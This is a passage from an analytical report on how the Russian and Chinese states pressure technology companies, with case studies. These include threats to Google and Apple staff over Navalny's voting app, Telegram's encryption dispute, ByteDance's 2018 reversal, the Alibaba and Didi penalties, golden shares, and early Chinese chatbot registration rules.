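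Russia made more specific threats in private. The Washington Post reported in March 2022 that agents had come to the home of Google's most senior executive in Moscow and given her 24 hours to get the app taken down or go to prison. Google moved her to a hotel under an assumed name, but the same agents, whom the company believed to be from the FSB, came to her room and told her the deadline still stood. Within hours, the app was gone from both stores. Apple's main representative in Moscow had a similar experience. In an AFP report carried by RFE/RL, a source described "bullying tactics and threats of arrest" against Apple's employees. These accounts all come from anonymous sources, but several news organizations heard much the same story.

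More concessions followed while the polls were open. Google blocked Smart Voting material on YouTube at Roskomnadzor's request, and Russian users lost access to Google Docs that listed the recommended candidates. Apple reportedly switched off Private Relay, a feature that hides a user's browsing, for Russian customers. Feldstein and Weiss (2021) point out in *Sideswiped* that both companies had unusually profitable businesses in Russia and were unwilling to leave. That explains why they were open to pressure but not why they gave in when they did, because they had been just as profitable during the four weeks when they ignored the order, before their staff were threatened.

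Google restored the app soon after the election, according to Cult of Mac's *Putin opposition app returns to the App Store in Russia*, and Apple restored it about seven months after removing it. The policy still counts as "dropped" because a voting guide is of little use after the vote.

Telegram also removed Smart Voting's bot, an automated account that gave out the recommendations, even though Telegram had no employees in Russia whom officials could arrest. According to The Moscow Times (2024), Durov said Telegram had followed the two app stores, whose owners "dictate the rules of the game" to developers. If he was right, officials could put pressure on a company with no staff in Russia by threatening the staff of companies it depended on.

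### The law on local offices

The Russian authorities had been interested in foreign companies' employees for years. In June 2014, a private security service put Google's chief Russian lobbyist, Marina Zhunich, under surveillance, according to the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). In July 2021, Putin signed the "landing law", which required foreign technology companies with more than 500,000 visitors from Russia to set up a physical presence there that would be accountable for violations of Russian law. ETCentric's *Big Tech in Spotlight as Russia Censors News of Ukraine War* reports that officials gave companies including Meta, Apple, Google, TikTok and Twitter until the end of February 2022 to comply. Penalties ranged from a ban on advertising to a complete block.

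A government can have decent reasons to require a local office, since citizens need somewhere to take complaints. India introduced a similar requirement in the same year. But where no court will restrain the security service, a local office also gives officials employees they can arrest. Google's executive had 24 hours to comply, whereas the company could contest a fine for years.

Google already had an office in Moscow in September 2021, so the leverage that officials used then didn't come from the landing law. The law would have extended that leverage to companies that served Russians from abroad. According to CSCE's *Dictators, Inc* (2021), Russian opposition politician Vladimir Milov suggested at a US government briefing that November that companies could operate in Russia without a physical presence, and should publish the demands they receive.

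### Google without a Russian office

Google soon had to do something close to what Milov had suggested. In March 2022, Fortune (2022) reported that Google had begun quietly moving staff out of Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. Authorities then seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which could no longer pay its roughly 100 employees. *Google just declared bankruptcy in Russia* (Meyer, 2022) reports that the subsidiary announced its insolvency in May and that Google promised to keep its free services running for Russians.

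Russian authorities had been fining Google since at least December 2018, when it refused to connect its search engine to a state system. The largest penalty came from a private lawsuit. In 2020 two pro-Kremlin outlets, Tsargrad and RIA FAN, sued Google for blocking their YouTube accounts. The courts ordered Google to restore the accounts and set a penalty of 100,000 rubles a day, about $1,300, doubling every week until it obeyed. At that rate, the penalty on a single claim would pass 91 quintillion rubles within 47 weeks. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, reports that the courts eventually ended the doubling as of October 2023, when they declared Google's Russian subsidiary bankrupt, and fixed the total at 91.5 quintillion rubles, or $1.2 quintillion.

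Nobody can collect such a sum, which is many times the world's annual output, so smaller claims could hurt Google more. In February 2026 a Moscow court ordered Google Ireland to return over $2.1 billion to the bankrupt subsidiary. The subsidiary's managers have asked courts in more than ten countries to enforce Russian judgments. The Insider reports that a Belgian court froze €115 million of Google's assets as a precaution, and that a Paris court ordered the seizure of all shares in Google France. Leaving Russia therefore reduced the state's power over Google but did not end it, because some foreign courts will at least consider a bankruptcy trustee's claim.

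Google's behavior changed once it had no staff or business in Russia. In spring 2025 Roskomnadzor ordered it to remove 212 apps for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let users get around censorship by routing their traffic through another country. Only six of the apps became unavailable, according to TechRadar's *Russia demands over 200 VPNs are removed from the Play Store*. In February 2026 a court fined Google 22.8 million rubles (roughly $300,000) for ignoring earlier orders, and another 233 orders followed in March.

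Google was less firm about search. Platforma counted 355 Russian requests between 2022 and 2025 to remove about 1.4 million links from Google's results, and estimates that Google removed 53 to 61 percent of them. Many of the links led to anti-war reporting or legal advice for men avoiding conscription. Russia still throttled and then blocked YouTube in 2024 and 2025. It had blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022, after Meta refused broader demands to censor coverage of the war, so Google's partial compliance may have delayed the YouTube block by two or three years. Officials may also have waited because YouTube was more popular and they had no good replacement.

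### Apple's removal of VPN apps

Apple stopped selling its products in Russia in March 2022 but kept the App Store open there. It removed seven apps at the Russian authorities' request that year, 12 in 2023 and 171 in 2024. In 2025 it removed 1,213, more than in all other countries combined, according to Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The figure for China was 196.

Apple doesn't list the apps it removed. The investigative outlet iStories believes most of those removed in 2025 were VPNs (Meduza, *Apple removed 1,213 apps at Russia's internet regulator's request in 2025*, 2026). The apps removed in 2024 included about 98 VPNs, the app of the US-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty and another election app from Navalny's team.

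Apple's human rights policy, published in 2020, gives it some justification for complying with such demands. Apple promises to follow the higher standard where national law and international human rights standards differ, but to respect national law where the two conflict. Censors can usually cite a law, so the policy fails to protect free expression in the cases where users need it most. Russian digital rights groups and others argued in an open letter published by Human Rights Watch (2024) that Apple had the means to resist and should follow Google's example.

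Money doesn't easily explain why Apple acted differently from Google, because Apple had little revenue left in Russia to protect. Apple may still have had staff or contracts there, and its public statements don't settle the question. Another possible reason is that a blocked App Store would have harmed iPhone owners more, since most of them depend on it, whereas Android users can install apps from outside Google's store.

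### Telegram's encryption keys

Russian law required messaging services to give the FSB the keys for decrypting users' messages. When the agency asked Telegram for its keys in 2017, Telegram refused, saying it was technically unable to comply.

Telegram cannot read messages in its "secret chats" because they are end-to-end encrypted, meaning the keys exist only on the two users' devices. No threat to its staff can therefore make it hand those messages over. Telegram stores ordinary chats on its own servers and holds the keys, which it says it splits between countries so that no single court can compel it to use them. It could have handed over ordinary chats but chose not to, and the location of its staff and servers helped it refuse.

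A Moscow court ordered Telegram blocked in April 2018 after a hearing of less than half an hour. Telegram moved its traffic among addresses rented from Amazon and Google, and Roskomnadzor blocked those too. Amnezia, a VPN maker with a stake in the subject, says the campaign blocked 15 million addresses and disrupted banks, universities and shops. Telegram kept working for most Russians. Roskomnadzor lifted the ban in June 2020, citing Durov's stated willingness to fight terrorism and extremism. By then Telegram had improved its removal of extremist channels, and government departments were using the service. There is no public evidence that Telegram surrendered any encryption keys.

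In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted the technical argument that requiring a company to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages would weaken the protection of all users, and found the requirement disproportionate. Russia had left the Council of Europe two years earlier and ignored the judgment.

Russia's second attempt to block Telegram was much more effective. The authorities stopped calls on the app in August 2025 and slowed the whole service in February 2026. In early April, only about 5% of attempts to reach Telegram without a VPN succeeded, according to *Russia blocks Telegram and cracks down on VPNs* (2026) from the Warsaw-based Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW). Durov claimed that 65 million Russians still used it every day through VPNs. The block also hurt the government. Pro-Kremlin channels lost about 40% of their views in late March, while opposition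 channels lost only 17% because their readers were more used to VPNs.

On July 29, 2026, the FSB charged Durov with aiding terrorism, which carries a sentence of up to life in prison. It said that Telegram had refused to delete channels that Ukrainian intelligence used to prepare attacks, and that 46 Russians aged 12 to 22 had been arrested after being recruited through a dating chatbot. *Russia charges Telegram founder Durov with aiding terrorism* (Gea, 2026) reports that the Kremlin and the defense ministry were still posting on Telegram every day. Any government would pursue the recruitment of teenagers for sabotage, but the chatbot's operators also run communities on VK and on Max, the state-backed messaging app, and *Russia accuses Telegram founder Pavel Durov of aiding terrorism* (Meduza, 2026) found no sign of official complaints about either. As of late November, Telegram still required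 a VPN or a proxy, according to *Does Telegram Work in Russia?* (Domingo, 2026).

The refusal has therefore kept messages private but has not kept the service available. Signal, which encrypts every conversation end to end, is also blocked in Russia. Being technically unable to comply is a defense only against demands for data, since the operator of an app store can always delete an app.

Durov changed course after French police arrested him near Paris in August 2024 over Telegram's failure to act against crime on the platform. A month later, Telegram announced that it would give the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. It also began to block more channels. Durov had access to lawyers and independent courts in France, unlike Google's executive in Moscow, yet Telegram changed its policy more after his few days in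 custody than it had after Russia blocked it for two years.

### Yahoo and Shi Tao

In an earlier case in China, Shi Tao, a journalist in Changsha, used his Yahoo account in April 2004 to send a website in New York his notes on an official directive. The directive told the Chinese press how to handle the fifteenth anniversary of the Tiananmen Square killings. State security officers asked Yahoo's Chinese business who owned the account, and it told them. A court sentenced Shi to ten years in prison in 2005 for leaking state secrets, and the written verdict cited the information from Yahoo.

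Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, said the company had to comply with local law wherever it did business. Its general counsel, Michael Callahan, told the US Congress in 2006 that refusing could have exposed employees in China to criminal charges, including imprisonment. He also said Yahoo had not known what the investigation was about. In fact, the police notice had mentioned state secrets, and Callahan apologized to Congress in 2007. Yahoo settled a lawsuit with the families of Shi and another prisoner that November. Shi left prison in 2013.

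In October 2008 Yahoo, Google and Microsoft, together with human rights groups, academics and investors, founded the Global Network Initiative (GNI). Member companies promise to read government demands narrowly, ask for them in writing, challenge those that appear unlawful, and assess the risks to users before entering a market. Independent assessors periodically examine how well the companies keep these promises, though they rely heavily on material the companies supply.

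The Global Network Initiative (GNI) makes it harder for a company to give in to a government quietly, and it prompts the company to think about where it stores data before an official asks for it. But GNI cannot fine members or protect their employees. Google was a member in September 2021, when it removed Alexei Navalny's voting app from its Russian app store.

### Google's withdrawal from China

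Google had designed its Chinese service to avoid Yahoo's problem. When it opened a Chinese search engine, google.cn, in January 2006, it agreed to remove results that the government banned, but told users whenever it did. It did not offer Gmail or its blogging service from inside China, so that it would hold no personal messages there for the police to demand. Google argued that a censored site would give people more information than its uncensored one, which the Chinese authorities often slowed or blocked.

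In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property and tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. It said it would no longer censor search results on google.cn, and in March it redirected the site to its uncensored one in Hong Kong. David Drummond, its chief legal officer, wrote that executives in the United States had made the decisions and that none of the staff in China "can, or should, be held responsible for them." Google evidently saw the danger to its several hundred employees there. It gave up search in China but kept some of them in the country to sell advertising and do research.

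No report describes agents giving a Google employee in Beijing a day to reverse the decision. Chinese officials could accept the result because Baidu, a domestic rival, already had most of the market and took much of Google's share. Officials in Moscow, by contrast, needed an app removed before the polls opened.

Google later considered returning to China with a censored search app, a secret project called Dragonfly that The Intercept revealed in August 2018. About 1,400 employees signed a protest letter, and members of Congress questioned Google's chief executive about the project. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated it. In the inequality R > q(1 − j)L, the staff had raised R, what the company would lose by reversing its policy, but they could do so only because somebody leaked the plan.

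### Apple's iCloud data

Apple had far more to lose in China. Its sales in the region, including Hong Kong and Taiwan, were about $52 billion in its 2018 financial year, a fifth of its total, and Chinese factories assembled most of its products. A cybersecurity law that took effect in 2017 tightened the rules on storing Chinese users' data within the country. In February 2018 Apple moved its mainland customers' iCloud accounts, which store photos, documents and phone backups, to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data, a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Apple also moved the encryption keys for those accounts to China.

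The keys had been in the United States, where the law restricted what Apple could give to a foreign police force. After the move, Chinese authorities could use their own legal system to demand the data. Apple said it kept control of the keys and had built no back door. Feldstein and Weiss cite a 2021 New York Times investigation, which found that government agencies may be able to reach data on the state-owned servers but found no proof that they had done so. Apple kept the wording of its privacy promise while the protection behind it weakened in China, so the case belongs under "narrowed."

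### Which factor predicts whether a policy survives?

| Case | Staff in the country | Revenue at stake | Technically able to comply? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo, Shi Tao's identity, 2004 | Yes | Small, with hopes of growth | Yes | Dropped |
| Google, search in China, 2010 | Yes, several hundred | Small share of its total | Yes | Kept by leaving |
| Apple, iCloud in China, 2018 | Yes | Very large | Yes | Narrowed |
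| Telegram, encryption keys in Russia, from 2017 | No | Little | Only for ordinary chats | Kept, but service blocked |
| Google, voting app, 2021 | Yes, about 100 | Substantial | Yes | Dropped, later restored |
| Apple, voting app, 2021 | Yes | Substantial | Yes | Dropped, later restored |
| Google, VPN apps in Russia, from 2024 | No working office | Almost none | Yes | Mostly kept |
| Apple, VPN apps in Russia, from 2022 | Unclear | Little | Yes | Dropped |

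Having staff in the country looks like the best predictor of whether a company gave way, but only by a small margin. The rule that companies with local staff give way and companies without them hold out fits six of the seven cases where the facts are clear, and fails for Google in 2010. A rule based on revenue fits six of eight cases, and fails for Yahoo and for Apple's VPN removals. One new document about Apple's presence in Russia could change the ranking.

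The table also has only eight rows, from four companies, and they aren't independent. Google lost its Russian staff and its Russian revenue at about the same time, so its later resistance could be due to either. The sample probably overrepresents surrender too, because a jailed journalist or a missing app attracts attention, while a demand that officials drop after a company refuses attracts little. The better argument that staff mattered comes from September 2021, when the same two companies ignored a legal order for four weeks, then obeyed it within hours of threats to particular people.

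### The case for staying

Apple has defended removing apps by saying that it might otherwise be unable to operate an App Store in Russia, because it would be breaking Russian law. It added that the US government had encouraged it to stay because "democratic principles are best aided through the availability of these services," as quoted in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Apple reveals it bowed to Kremlin pressure to remove 190 apps* (2026). Google made a similar case for its Chinese search engine in 2006. The argument has some force, since a Russian with an iPhone still gets security updates and most of the apps that people elsewhere use, and would gain little if Apple left.

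A company can often keep serving people in a country after it has closed its office there. Google did so in Russia, where YouTube stayed available for more than two years after the subsidiary announced its bankruptcy. This was possible because engineers had built Russia's internet to be open to the outside world, as Feldstein and Weiss point out. China's filters were already strong enough in 2010 to make a foreign search engine unreliable, and Chinese authorities later blocked Google's Hong Kong site. Russia's filters have improved since 2018, so Russians now need VPNs to use services run from abroad. Apple's removal of VPN apps makes VPNs harder to get, which makes it harder for other companies to leave Russia without abandoning their users there.

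## How does the Chinese state steer its large internet firms?

Google could give up search in China because it earned most of its money elsewhere. China's own internet firms are more like Yandex, because most of their revenue, staff and founders are at home. Alibaba runs online marketplaces, Tencent owns the messaging app WeChat, and ByteDance owns TikTok and its Chinese sister app, Douyin. Private founders built all three, but officials can press them through sudden enforcement, tiny shareholdings, Communist Party organizations inside the companies, and laws that require them to help with intelligence work. ByteDance gave in to state pressure in April 2018, three years before state bodies took a share in its main Chinese unit.

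### ByteDance's reversal in 2018

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, started the news app Jinri Toutiao ("today's headlines") in 2012. According to Qu and Shen, he wanted algorithms to recommend the articles, without employing reporters or editors. By 2016 the company claimed 175 million monthly users, who spent an average of 76 minutes a day on the app. That December Zhang told the magazine Caijing that media organizations need values and have to educate people. "We don't do that," he said, as translated by TechNode (2017). He thought Toutiao's job was to distribute information efficiently and give users what they wanted. Yandex made a similar claim about its headlines.

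People's Daily, the Party's official newspaper, attacked the news app Toutiao in September 2017, arguing that people who read only what they like never encounter other viewpoints. Critics of Facebook had the same worry. As China Media Project points out, Toutiao's algorithm might also stop showing official news to readers who took no interest in it, which probably gave Chinese officials another reason to dislike it.

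Zhang had begun to retreat before the crisis of April 2018. In January, after the internet regulator acted against Toutiao's content, the company planned to hire 2,000 content monitors, giving priority to Party members (Lai 2018). On March 20, Zhang told an interviewer at Tsinghua University that thousands of people already checked the quality of Toutiao's content and that his colleagues selected some topics for every user to see. His remarks, translated in Pandaily's *Bytedance CEO Zhang Yiming at Tsinghua University* (2020), suggest that the app was never as automatic as he had implied.

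State television criticized Toutiao's advertising nine days later. On April 4 the media regulator announced "rectification measures" against the company, and app stores removed Toutiao around this time. On April 10 the regulator ordered ByteDance to close Neihan Duanzi, a joke-sharing app with 17 million users, according to Caixin Global's *Regulator Finds Nothing to Laugh About With Joke-Sharing App* (2018).

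Zhang published an apology at about four the next morning. He wrote that he had not slept, that the joke app had carried content at odds with "socialist core values", that the company had relied too much on technology, and that those values must guide technology. He promised Party education for all staff, wider distribution of official media, a stronger role for the editor in chief and an increase in reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. China Media Project, which translated the letter, compares it to a *jiantao*, the self-criticism that people in political trouble wrote before China's economic reforms.

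Zhang's claim that ByteDance conveyed no values counts as "dropped" because he adopted Xi Jinping's political slogans within a day of the closure order, though the company's customers hadn't asked for them. Some of the rest has an ordinary explanation. The jokes were vulgar rather than political, Zhang admitted to a problem with fake advertising, and Facebook had 7,500 reviewers of its own, by Sixth Tone's count, so ByteDance might well have hired more reviewers anyway.

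In the inequality R > q(1 − j)L, R was small. ByteDance lost little by dropping the claim that Toutiao had no editors, because few readers had chosen Toutiao for that reason. L may have been the whole company, since Pandaily's annotators say its survival was in doubt that spring. ByteDance later revived the joke app as Pipixia.

### Ant's share sale

Ant Group, the payments and lending company that Jack Ma founded as an offshoot of Alibaba, planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. It expected to raise about $35 billion, which would have been a world record. On October 24 Ma gave a speech in which he criticized financial regulators and said that Chinese banks thought like pawnshops. On November 2 the central bank and three other regulators summoned him, and officials warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks, as Fortune (2020)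 reported. The next day the Shanghai exchange halted the listing there, and Ant then suspended the Hong Kong listing.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) gives two reasons why the company "may no longer meet the conditions" for listing. Regulators had summoned Ma and Ant's top executives, and Ant had reported a change in the regulatory environment. Officials had brought about both within days of the sale.

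There were good reasons for stricter rules. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but kept only about 2% of them on its own books, so banks and other investors would bear most of the losses if borrowers defaulted. But this was publicly known before Ma's speech, and regulators had already cleared the sale. Anne Stevenson-Yang, an investment analyst, told Fortune that regulators were letting Ma know "what his place is". Both explanations may be right, since officials may have left a real problem alone until the speech gave them another reason to act.

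### Alibaba's antitrust fine and Didi's data review

The competition regulator raided Alibaba on December 24, 2020. On April 10, 2021, it fined the company 18.228 billion yuan ($2.8 billion), or 4% of its 2019 revenue in China, for forcing merchants into exclusive arrangements. In a notice to shareholders, *Administrative Penalty Decision of Anti-Monopoly Investigation* (2021), Alibaba Group said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity" and would have to send the regulator compliance reports for three years.

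Such exclusive arrangements can harm merchants and rivals, and competition authorities in Europe or the United States might have objected too. But a Western firm would probably have spent years in court. Alibaba gave up its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing, and the regulator issued its decision four days after presenting its objections, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. Two days later, the authorities also ordered Ant to restructure, as Slaughter and May note.

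Didi, a ride-hailing company, sold shares in New York at the end of June 2021, reportedly after ignoring official warnings to wait. On July 2 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, announced a cybersecurity review. The review ended a year later, when the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan ($1.2 billion) and fined its founder, Cheng Wei, and its president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. By then, Didi's share price had collapsed and the company had left the New York exchange.

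The CAC's findings, translated by Webster (2022) in *Translation*, describe serious abuses. Didi had collected 107 million items of facial recognition data, taken nearly 12 million screenshots from users' photo albums and stored 57.8 million drivers' identity numbers unencrypted. Officials said the violations began in June 2015, so they went unpunished for six years before the review. The CAC also accused Didi of endangering national security and of "feigning compliance", but kept the security findings secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the fine was for mistreating users and how much was for disobeying officials.

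The fine exceeded 4% of Didi's annual revenue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022), close to the 5% maximum under China's Personal Information Protection Law. That law took effect in November 2021, four months after the review began. The CAC said Didi's violations had continued after that date, but Didi could not have calculated its largest possible fine from the laws in force when it listed its shares.

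An unnamed CAC official said the agency would publicize typical cases to "let each case be a warning". Punishing Didi raised other firms' estimates of q and L in the inequality.

### What the campaign cost

Share prices give a rough idea of L. Investors were "reeling" after the suspension of Ant's IPO, according to AFP's *Ant Group's shock IPO suspension hammers Alibaba shares* (2020). Shares in Alibaba, which owned about a third of Ant, fell about 8% in New York, a loss of more than $60 billion and over twenty times the later antitrust fine. On the first trading day after that fine, Alibaba's shares rose about 6.5% in Hong Kong. Investors seem to have feared an open-ended investigation more than a record fine. Press criticism can also be expensive. Tencent's shares fell 4.44% in July 2017 after People's Daily attacked one of its games, TechNode reports.

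The economic damage from the whole campaign is much harder to measure. Alibaba and Tencent together lost more than $1 trillion in market value between their peaks in 2020 and 2021 and their low point in October 2022. But in those years China also had Covid lockdowns and a property slump, the United States was threatening to delist Chinese companies, and rising interest rates hurt technology shares everywhere. Share price changes on the day of an announcement avoid most of these complications, but they miss slower damage, such as the companies that people decided not to start.

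### Special management shares

A special management share is China's version of a golden share, usually a stake of about 1%. *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2026), by Sayari, a firm that sells corporate data, traces the idea to a plan to let media companies raise private and foreign money without the government losing control over them. In 2016 the media regulator advised state investors to demand at least 1%, a board seat and the right to review content. The following year, according to Sayari, the CAC ordered online news services to adopt the system.

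The best-documented case is ByteDance's main Chinese unit, which holds licenses for Douyin and Toutiao. In April 2021 three state bodies, one of them a fund connected to the CAC, bought 1% of it for 2 million yuan, about $300,000. The company charter, described in a Financial Times investigation republished by NZ Herald, let the state investors nominate one of three directors. They chose Wu Shugang, a Party official who had supervised online commentary at the CAC. Wu gained a say over strategy, investment and executive pay. The other two directors could outvote him on some issues, but they needed his approval to appoint or dismiss the editor in chief. He could also chair a content safety committee or choose its chair.

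Wu's powers covered the headlines directly, unlike those attached to Yandex's golden share. ByteDance had already promised in 2018 to promote official media, so the state's share in ByteDance cannot explain that reversal. It seems more likely that the share made an existing relationship permanent. The charter sets out Wu's powers, but there is no public record of him overruling the company.

ByteDance said the unit had no input into its global operations. NDTV confirmed from corporate records that the state's stake is in the Chinese subsidiary. This limits Wu's legal powers, but the state can still pressure ByteDance's managers in Beijing by other means.

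State investors obtained similar terms at other firms. A 1% shareholder in the Chinese unit of Weibo, a social network, can appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions, according to Asia Business Daily's *Securing Shares and Appointing Directors*. In January 2023 a fund under the CAC took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary to tighten control over a video service and a web browser, people involved told the Financial Times.

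Companies bargained over who would hold the shares. Tencent wanted a government body from Shenzhen, its home city, instead of the CAC's fund in Beijing. The video site Bilibili asked for one from Shanghai. A local government that depends on a company for jobs and taxes may be a friendlier shareholder.

### Party committees

The Communist Party's constitution calls for a Party organization in any workplace with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires firms to support that organization's activities. Large internet companies therefore have Party committees, made up mostly of their own employees. In a state-owned company, the board must consult the committee before major decisions, but a committee in a private company usually has no such formal power. It recruits members, holds study sessions and passes on what the Party wants.

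ByteDance vice-president Zhang Fuping also served as Party secretary, which gave the company's Party committee access to senior management without a seat on the board. When Zhang Yiming apologized in 2018, he listed Party work first among his remedies. Toutiao preferred Party members as reviewers, which gave them a part in everyday decisions about content.

The state also sends officials into companies. In September 2019 the city of Hangzhou said it would send officials to 100 private firms, including Alibaba. The city said they would help the firms with bureaucracy, which may have been part of the purpose. Asia Business Daily reports that the CAC has regularly sent managers to major internet firms.

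It is hard to say how much difference the Party committees make. Their members depend on the company for salaries and promotions, so they may represent the company's interests to the Party as well as the Party's to the company. A committee might also warn managers early about what officials want, so that the company changes its policies before officials demand it, and outsiders would seldom hear of this.

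### The National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work according to law". In *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, Tanner (2017) reads this as a broad duty. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies demand help, and the law does not define intelligence or expressly allow anyone to refuse. Anyone who obstructs intelligence work risks up to fifteen days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. Tanner notes that the law does not distinguish obstruction from failing to help.

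Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law, argued in 2024 for a narrower reading of Article 7. He said that it has no enforcement mechanism of its own, and that the phrase "according to law" may make it subject to limits in other statutes, including those on personal data. He also pointed to Article 11, which ties intelligence work to threats with a foreign connection. In the National People's Congress' *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), Article 8 requires agencies to respect human rights and Article 27 lets people report abuses, but the law sets out no way to suspend a demand while someone contests it.

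Legal scholars disagree about why the law's wording changed. A draft from May 2017 listed "enterprises" among those who had to help, but the final version refers only to "organizations". Tanner thinks the drafters had to soften the text, while Carlsson (2025), in *Kinas underrättelselag*, thinks they deliberately chose a word that covers every kind of organization. Either way, the change is unlikely to help a company, because a company is plainly an organization.

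Huawei, the telecommunications equipment maker, had the most at stake in this dispute because foreign governments feared that it would have to spy on their networks. According to the Financial Times, Huawei commissioned a legal opinion from the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun and gave it to the US communications regulator. The opinion concluded that the law did not reach Huawei's subsidiaries and employees outside China. But the Swedish law firm Mannheimer Swartling concluded in 2019 that the law could apply to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries.

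Donald Clarke, a law professor at George Washington University, made a more basic objection to Zhong Lun's argument. According to Wccftech's *US Legal Expert*, he considers Chinese courts an arm of the state, so a favorable reading of a statute would not protect Huawei. Carlsson similarly concludes that the law changed little in practice for Chinese citizens and firms, because custom and the state's power over them make it hard to refuse its requests. Daum also accepts that a direct request from the security services would be hard to resist.

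Some older evidence for this comes from an interview excerpted in Schneier's *Huawei and Chinese Surveillance*. Wan, a former technology executive, recalled that state security officials told him they were sending people to work at his company and that he should treat them "like regular employees". He was describing a time when Huawei was still a small startup, decades before Article 7. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that a company deciding whether to trust a Chinese partner should give less weight to the wording of the 2017 law than to whether a court would stop an official who exceeded it.

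### Firms that refused

Alibaba once fought a regulator in public, and the regulator partly backed down. In January 2015 the State Administration for Industry and Commerce published a survey in which only 37% of the goods it sampled from Taobao, Alibaba's main marketplace, were genuine. Taobao accused a named official of misconduct and said it would file a complaint. Within days the agency withdrew a harsher report from its website and said the report had no legal force. Jack Ma then met the agency's head and promised to do more about counterfeits. In 2018 the government merged the agency into the regulator that fined Alibaba in 2021.

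Alibaba and Tencent also kept valuable data from the central bank. In 2018 the bank backed a new credit bureau, Baihang, and brought in eight private companies as shareholders, including affiliates of Ant and Tencent. These companies were supposed to supply data about their borrowers. In September 2019 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to hand over their customers' loan data. Sharing it would have helped competing lenders. Two years later, with Ant under pressure to restructure, its consumer credit service said it would share customers' records with the central bank's own credit database.

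The credit data case shows that a large company could refuse a state body for years without an obvious penalty. It also shows that a company's past refusals are a poor guide to whether it will refuse again. The data was just as valuable to Ant in 2021 as in 2019, but officials had become much more willing to punish the company.

### Ownership and cycles

Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng, in *Beyond Ownership* (2015), argue that state ownership of a Chinese company matters less than outsiders think. Large private and state-owned firms both depend on officials for licenses, finance and protection from competitors, and in return they carry out state policies. Milhaupt and Zheng found that the founders or controllers of 95 of the 100 largest private firms, and of eight of the ten largest internet firms, were current or former members of political bodies such as people's congresses. They conclude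 that the state has more control over private companies than its shareholdings suggest, and less over state-owned ones.

ByteDance's reversal fits this account well, because the company gave way when the state had no known share in its main unit. The figures on political bodies are weaker evidence, because a seat in a people's congress may show that the Party controls a businessman, but it may equally show that he has gained influence over officials or that the Party honors anyone who becomes rich. The theory also does not easily explain why Alibaba defied a regulator in 2015 but waived a hearing in 2021, since it was just as dependent on officials in both years.

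The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang tries to explain the timing in *High Wire* (2024). In her account, Chinese regulation swings from lax to harsh and back. While the top leaders favor growth, agencies hesitate to act against successful companies, and problems build up. Once the leaders signal that they want action, agencies compete to show their zeal, and few people dare to warn that they are going too far. Share prices and investment fall, and the leaders eventually retreat. Companies can't easily stop the process in court, so the main limit on it is the leaders' own worry about the economy.

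Zhang's theory would lead us to expect Didi's six unpunished years, the rush of cases after November 2020, and the easing that followed. According to Datenna's *China's crackdown on Big Tech*, Guo Shuqing, a senior banking regulator, announced the end of the campaign in early 2023. A fine of about 7.1 billion yuan that July largely closed Ant's case. But this single large cycle is a weak test of the theory, because Zhang published her book after these events and built the theory partly to explain them.

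Control over content doesn't follow the cycle very closely. Officials forced ByteDance to change course in 2018, when regulators were still leaving Alibaba's exclusive contracts and Didi's data collection alone. The CAC's fund took its stake in the Alibaba subsidiary in January 2023, the same month as Guo's announcement. The state seems to have relaxed its control over finance and competition while continuing to tighten its control over what people could read and watch. A company's policy on credit data might therefore survive for several years between campaigns, but a refusal to promote official news would be much less likely to last.

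The softer line continued in 2025. Xi met leading entrepreneurs, including Ma, in Beijing in February, and a law on promoting the private economy took effect in May. It promises private firms equal treatment and forbids officials to impose fines without a legal basis. The law could raise j, the chance that a court stops a punishment in time, if judges are willing to enforce it against powerful agencies. Ma's return to favor isn't evidence that they are, because he owed it to an invitation from Xi, not to a court.

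## What does the Chinese state now demand of its AI firms?

Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs in February 2025 did little to loosen state control over artificial intelligence. Before opening a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must register it and show that the model refuses certain questions. Officials have reportedly restricted foreign travel by leading researchers, and in April 2026 they ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a startup that had already moved to Singapore. The government publishes detailed rules for chatbots, but most of what outsiders know about its demands on travel, chips and military work comes from anonymous sources.

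### Registering a chatbot

In July 2023 the CAC and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarizes the main duties. Generative AI must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion, harm the nation's image or undermine national unity. Providers must also complete a security assessment and register the algorithm before releasing any service that could shape public opinion or mobilize people, a category that includes almost any public chatbot.

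The provider has to file twice, registering the algorithm with the central CAC and the generative service with the CAC's provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026, in *Cybersecurity 2026*). An app that only calls someone else's registered model needs just a local registration, but it must show users the model's name and filing number.

By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the full filing and 955 apps had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed the filing, compared with 238 in all of 2024, so the state is evidently not trying to keep the number of chatbots low. But these figures leave out rejections, so they can't show how many companies failed or changed their models to pass.

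### The test questions

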